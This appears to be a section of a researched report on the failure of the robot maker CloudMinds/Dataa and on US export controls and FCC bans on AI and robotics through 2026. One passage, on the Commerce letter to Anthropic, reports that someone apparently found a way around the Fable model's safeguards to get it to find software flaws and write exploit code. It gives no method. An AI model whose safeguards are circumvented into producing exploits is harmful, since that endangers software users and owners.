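The crisis became public in March 2025. On March 17, Dataa's executives signed a partnership with a local robotics company in Xiamen. A week later, a court enforcement order required Dataa to pay 21.76 million yuan, and it was facing more than 20 lawsuits, mostly over supplies and intellectual property. By the end of the month, reporters had found its offices empty. According to Zhang in *Datta Robotics Founder Dismisses Reports of Company Closure*, the Guangzhou branch had closed and had been without utilities for days. A former employee told the Securities Times that the company was not officially bankrupt but was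 "basically in the 'ICU'".

Huang denied that Dataa was closing. The company told Qiao that its 2024 revenue was about 600 million yuan and that it had between 200 million and 300 million yuan of new or pending orders. It was trying to calm its creditors, so it had a reason to overstate its revenue. The reported figure equals about $83 million, roughly a third less than CloudMinds had reported for 2018. A company can record that much revenue and still fail to pay its staff, especially if its customers pay late.

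By October 2026 a court had accepted a case for Dataa's liquidation, according to 香港01's contributed article *泡沫破裂？* (2026). It is unclear which of the group's companies the case covers. Creditors were already trying to collect 35.3 million yuan through court enforcement. The article treats this sum as the company's total debt, contrasts it with the peak valuation of 22.3 billion yuan, and suggests that it brought the company down. The comparison is misleading because Dataa could have owed far more to employees and suppliers whose claims had not reached enforcement.

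### Why the money ran out

The company's explanation changed between 2020, when Huang blamed American sanctions, and 2025, when Dataa blamed tight funding for technology companies worldwide and the withdrawal of US dollar investors. Dataa described the result as a short-term cash flow crisis. In Qiao's account, Dataa did not complain of any shortage of American parts or software.

Export controls may have contributed to the lack of dollar investment. The Entity List does not ban investment in a company on it, but an American fund might still prefer not to own a stake in one. But Dataa's investors also had ordinary reasons to leave, and the Vision Fund had refused to give it more money by January 2020, before the listing.

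Tight funding is not a complete explanation either, because investors were funding other robot companies. Investment in Chinese humanoid robots exceeded 7 billion yuan in 2024, the year Dataa stopped paying wages. Investment in the wider robotics industry reached nearly 70 billion yuan in 2025, according to *两年近30家机器人公司倒下* (张, 2026), an article on almost 30 failed robot companies.

Dataa's critics instead blame its products and customers. Li writes that flexible joints made up more than 60% of a robot's cost and that the GingerXR model sold for over 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), too much for a household. Dataa claimed more than 300 partner institutions for its shared library of robot skills, but few developers took part. Much of its revenue came from pilot programmes for governments and companies. Such buyers might order a few robots for a trial and no more, so Dataa had to keep finding new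 customers while paying a large research staff.

Before any known US restriction, CloudMinds already depended on a handful of customers and earned very little from robots. Demand for robots that do practical work was still limited in 2026, even though humanoid sales were growing quickly. Of the 22,000 to 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, about 1,200 went to production work, while more than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection. Dataa had been trying to sell robots for practical jobs in airports and hospitals when that market was even smaller.

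Other Chinese robot companies failed in similar ways. 张 counts at least 29 that have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since the start of 2025, and attributes the failures the article examines to commercial causes. Yinghe Robotics, for example, spent two years on a factory project that the customer would not accept, and a court ordered it to return 26.9 million yuan. 张 says Dataa failed because it did not find a lasting, large-scale source of revenue and then ran out of cash.

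Export controls probably damaged CloudMinds' American business, which was small and already shrinking. There is much less evidence that they caused the collapse in China, where weak sales are enough to explain it. The best argument that they contributed is that CloudMinds needed its cloud software to make expensive robots useful, and the 2019 letter had reportedly cut its American engineers off from their colleagues in Beijing. Losing those engineers could have slowed the software work for years, but there were few of them, and no one has identified a product that Dataa delayed or a contract that it lost as a result.

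### Huang's new company

Huang is already chief scientist of another robotics company, 达塔机器人, which former Dataa staff set up in the eastern city of Jinan in August 2026. Its name differs from Dataa's by one character, and its chairman and chief executive is a former Dataa vice-president. A promotional article, 中金在线's *30亿元最大种子轮* (2026), says that the company completed its first funding round on the day it was registered, at a valuation of 3 billion yuan before the new money, but does not give the amount raised. Bojiang Capital, which had also invested in Dataa, led the round.

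The new company plans to run a shared cloud brain for other manufacturers' robots and charge for computing and software. This is close to CloudMinds' original idea, without the cost of building the machines. On 21 August it launched a cloud platform and a robot operating system. 中金在线's *机器人产业的“安卓时刻* (2026) says both build on the national platform that the science ministry entrusted to Dataa. Another promotional piece, 中金在线's *博将资本罗阗深度解读* (2026), says the new company holds many patents. It is unclear how a company only weeks old acquired them. If they came from Dataa, its creditors may want to know what the new company paid.

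BIS is not known to have added the Jinan company to the Entity List, so American suppliers can presumably sell to it under the ordinary export rules for China.

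## Comparable US controls on AI and robotics, 2019 to 2026

BIS added SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese AI companies that make facial-recognition software, to the Entity List in October 2019, before CloudMinds and on quite different grounds. CloudMinds was an early case only as a robot company listed because it might one day buy goods for the military. Later measures targeted AI more directly. Some relied on other legal powers, and a few restricted what foreign companies could sell in the United States, which the Entity List does not do.

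| Date | Target | Instrument | Stated ground | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | SenseTime, Megvii | Entity List | Part in abuses in Xinjiang | SenseTime sold shares in Hong Kong; Megvii never completed an offering |
| June 2020 | CloudWalk, Intellifusion | Entity List | Enabling abuses in Xinjiang | Both sold shares in Shanghai |
| June 2020 | CloudMinds | Entity List | Risk of buying for military end use | Raised money in China, then ran out of cash |
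| December 2020 | DJI | Entity List | Enabling abuses through surveillance | Kept selling drones in America; new models barred from December 2025 |
| March 2025 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Entity List | AI models and advanced chips for defence | Kept releasing models |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, an American company | Is-informed letter | Emerging technology and foreign military intelligence | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days |
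| July 2026 | New foreign-made mobile robots | FCC Covered List | Supply-chain and cybersecurity risks | At least one waiver |

### The surveillance companies

BIS listed SenseTime and Megvii on 9 October 2019, along with six other companies and 20 Chinese police and security bodies. It said all 28 were implicated in the repression of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, including mass detention and high-technology surveillance. The case for the listing was that facial recognition helps the police follow large numbers of people, and that American suppliers should not contribute to it. Unlike CloudMinds, which never had the chance to answer a specific charge, Megvii replied that only about 1% of its 2018 revenue had come from Xinjiang, and none in the first half of 2019.

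The rule that added CloudWalk and Intellifusion in June 2020 used similar wording. BIS (2020) said a police forensic institute and a textile company were "engaging in" activities against US foreign policy interests, while CloudWalk, Intellifusion and five other technology companies were "enabling" them. Both verbs describe present conduct, whereas BIS had only predicted what CloudMinds might do.

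CloudMinds nevertheless received slightly harsher terms. BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications to supply it with any item. For the Xinjiang group, BIS said it would review applications for certain protective, detection and medical items case by case, and applied the presumption only to everything else. The difference would hardly have mattered to a company that wanted processors, but it suggests that BIS did not match its terms to the seriousness of the accusation.

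Three of these four companies later went public. SenseTime raised about $740 million in Hong Kong in December 2021, CloudWalk listed in Shanghai in May 2022, and Intellifusion followed in April 2023. The fourth, Megvii, let a listing application in Hong Kong lapse and withdrew another in Shanghai in 2024.

SenseTime had been on the Entity List for two years when a different US restriction disrupted its share offering. A few days before trading was due to start, the US Treasury put the company on a separate list that bans Americans from investing in certain Chinese firms. SenseTime postponed the sale, excluded American investors and completed it before the end of the month.

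These sales are good evidence that an AI company on the Entity List could still raise money in China and Hong Kong, so the listing alone is a poor explanation for the collapse of CloudMinds. They are much weaker evidence that a listing does little harm, because nobody knows how large SenseTime would have become with free access to American chips. SenseTime's losses do not help answer this, since it had already lost 3.4 billion yuan in 2018, before BIS listed it. The four companies also sold mostly software to Chinese customers, whereas CloudMinds had to build machines and had its engineers divided between two countries.

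### DJI and SMIC

DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, has products more like CloudMinds', since a camera drone is in effect a flying robot. BIS added DJI to the Entity List on 18 December 2020 in a rule covering 77 parties. However, its reason for listing DJI was closer to its reason for listing SenseTime than to its reason for listing CloudMinds. BIS grouped DJI with companies it accused of enabling large-scale human rights abuses in China through genetic analysis or high-technology surveillance, or of helping repressive governments abroad.

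The same rule listed SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, over its alleged ties to the Chinese military industry. The licensing terms were more novel than the reason for the listing, because they depended on what SMIC could make with the items. BIS applied a presumption of denial to items needed specifically for making chips at 10 nanometres or below, roughly the most advanced generations of the time, and reviewed other applications case by case. CloudMinds' terms, set six months earlier, did not distinguish between advanced and ordinary items.

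DJI survived its addition to the Entity List, which restricted its purchases, and kept selling drones to Americans. The government later targeted those sales through the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which names communications equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. On 22 December 2025, five years after DJI's Entity List designation, the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components, as well as the equipment described in a section of the 2025 defence act that names DJI. This stopped DJI from bringing new models to the American market.

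### AI as a reason for listing

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is a non-profit research institute that publishes many of its models for anyone to download. BIS added it to the Entity List in March 2025, linking it to the development of large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. The institute's own technology was therefore part of the reason for its listing. BIS had said nothing about the quality of CloudMinds' software, and the ground it gave for listing that company could have applied to a manufacturer in an unrelated industry.

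Before listing the institute, BIS had listed Zhipu, a Chinese developer of language models, in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Since October 2022 it had also required licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China, whoever the buyer was. That rule treats the chips themselves as the danger, so BIS can largely avoid judging whether a particular company will supply the army, the question that makes the CloudMinds listing hard to assess.

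Military use is a reason for the controls in all of these cases, so AI capability has not replaced it. The government argues that a capable model can serve a military customer as readily as a civilian one, and that a supplier cannot check which it is serving. The academy called the decision baseless and asked BIS to withdraw it.

There is also the practical objection that published software and research generally fall outside the EAR. A listed institute can still read American papers, download openly released American models and publish its own work. In June 2025, three months after the listing, the academy released RoboBrain 2.0, a model that helps robots interpret what they see and plan tasks. The listing may still have reduced the academy's access to chips, and one release is little evidence either way.

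### Companies owned by listed companies

BIS's affiliates rule of September 2025 addressed the gap the CloudMinds listing had left around unlisted subsidiaries by covering companies at least half owned by listed parties, directly or through other companies. BIS added together the stakes of different listed owners, so holdings of 30% and 25% would be enough. If listed owners held less than half, an exporter had to treat their stake as a warning sign and look more closely.

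Under CloudMinds' 2019 structure, the rule would automatically have covered the research company in Shenzhen, which BIS did not name in 2020, because the listed Hong Kong company owned it. The rule would therefore have covered some of the group's research, but probably still not Cloudminds (Shenzhen) Holdings, which was controlled by contract and earned a large share of the revenue. Whether the rule covered the Chengdu company would have depended on who owned it.

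The rule did not apply to SoftBank because it extends restrictions from listed companies to the companies they own, not to their owners. The listed parent wholly owned the US unit, but a sale to that unit inside the United States would not ordinarily have been an export. The rule would cover the company that former Dataa staff founded in Jinan in 2026 only if listed companies owned at least half of it, and nobody has reported that they do.

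The argument for the rule is that a listed company can register a new subsidiary much faster than the End-User Review Committee can list one. The rule burdens suppliers, who must trace the owners of private companies through places such as the Cayman Islands, where records are hard to obtain. China objected strongly and expanded its rare earth controls within two weeks. Washington and Beijing then suspended both measures in a trade truce.

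The affiliates rule remains suspended in December 2026. The one-year suspension was due to end on 9 November, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it through 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason. At the same time, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities by two months and attributed the decision to trade talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The matching dates suggest that the rule has become something to bargain with, and that its future depends more on the talks than on how well it would work.

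### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the American AI company Anthropic an is-informed letter, the kind of notice it had probably sent CloudMinds in 2019. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, much as the 2019 letter could reportedly keep CloudMinds' Chinese staff in California from seeing American technology.

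Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic said it believed the government was concerned that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Without those safeguards, a user might get the model to find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown questions much of the legal reasoning but accepts that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the government some basis for its fear.

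Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It said the technique had found a few simple flaws, all already known, and that other companies' public models could find them without any such technique. It also argued that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to such attacks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying this. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and asked for a transparent process set out in law.

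The 2026 letter treated access to a model's answers as an export, which also raises a legal objection. Mayer Brown points out that BIS had never before controlled an AI model itself, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). BIS had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server was not an export if nobody transferred technology or source code. On that view, a robot in Beijing could have consulted CloudMinds' cloud brain in the United States without a licence, provided the user received only its answers.

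The department cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology and another to prevent items from reaching foreign military intelligence. The second power is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied equally to Canadian and Chinese citizens. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* that an American legal software company with developers in Canada challenged the letter in court. The outcome of the case is unclear.

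On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change.

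CloudMinds reportedly went most of a year without receiving a licence. Anthropic had much more leverage, with customers worldwide who noticed immediately, and it could offer to monitor what worried the government. CloudMinds could not easily have offered to give up its engineers in Beijing.

BIS (2026) has since announced a rule, in November, to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS does not have to list the customer first. If a Chinese robot company ran its cloud brain on rented chips in Malaysia, those chips could require a licence,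 though the company might not use enough computing to count as "significant".

### Robots in the American market

None of these export controls stopped American hotels from buying Chinese robots. On 28 July 2026, however, the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. The term means mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines. The commission may not authorise equipment on the list, so new models that need its authorisation, as most electronic devices do, cannot be imported or sold in the United States.

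The commission made this decision because the law requires it to add to its list any equipment that national security agencies have found to pose an unacceptable risk. A group convened by the White House had sent it such a finding the day before. FCC (2026) quotes the group's concern that hostile actors could use the data robots collect to spy on Americans, or could take control of the robots remotely. The group also feared that the country would come to depend on foreign suppliers.

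This security case fits CloudMinds' business much better than the reason BIS gave in 2020, because the company ran its robots from remote computers. A hostile government with access to that system might not need to hack anything. But BIS did not make this argument, and the Entity List would have been the wrong tool for it, since restricting exports of American chips does not protect people in the US from a robot's camera.

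The restriction applies to robots made in any foreign country, regardless of the manufacturer's nationality. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes a shift from naming risky suppliers to restricting whole categories of foreign technology. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the recent bans are widely understood to target China, whatever their wording. A restriction on a category is harder to evade than one on a named company, and CloudMinds' change of name to Dataa would have made no difference under it. The drawback is that a robot from a Japanese factory faces the same restriction as one from Shenzhen.

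The ban also covers less than the security case would suggest. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops can keep importing and selling models already authorised by the commission, owners can keep their robots, and purchases by federal agencies are unaffected. If a foreign government could take over a robot remotely, it could presumably do so as easily with a model authorised in June as with one submitted in August. The ban makes more sense as a way to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers over several years.

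Within three days, Unitree, a leading Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, warned in the prospectus for its Shanghai share offering that its future models might not be able to enter the American market, though its main existing products remained authorised. Ma (2026) reported this in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The Chinese analysts in the article argued that the ban could slow American robotics research. They are hardly neutral, but laboratories that rely on cheap imported robots could well have to pay more for their next ones. Unitree could tell investors about a public restriction straight away, whereas CloudMinds had left the 2019 letter out of its September filing.

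A manufacturer can ask the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, for a conditional approval. Applicants must disclose a good deal about their ownership, investors, suppliers and factories, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*. That would be awkward for a group as complicated as CloudMinds, though it would know what information it had to provide.

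The FCC has since granted its first waiver for robots, as the law firm Wiley reported in *Covered List Roundup*. The waiver went to the American chipmaker Intel for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. An American manufacturer that wants robots for its own factories is probably the easiest kind of applicant to approve, so the waiver is weak evidence of how a Chinese robot maker would fare.
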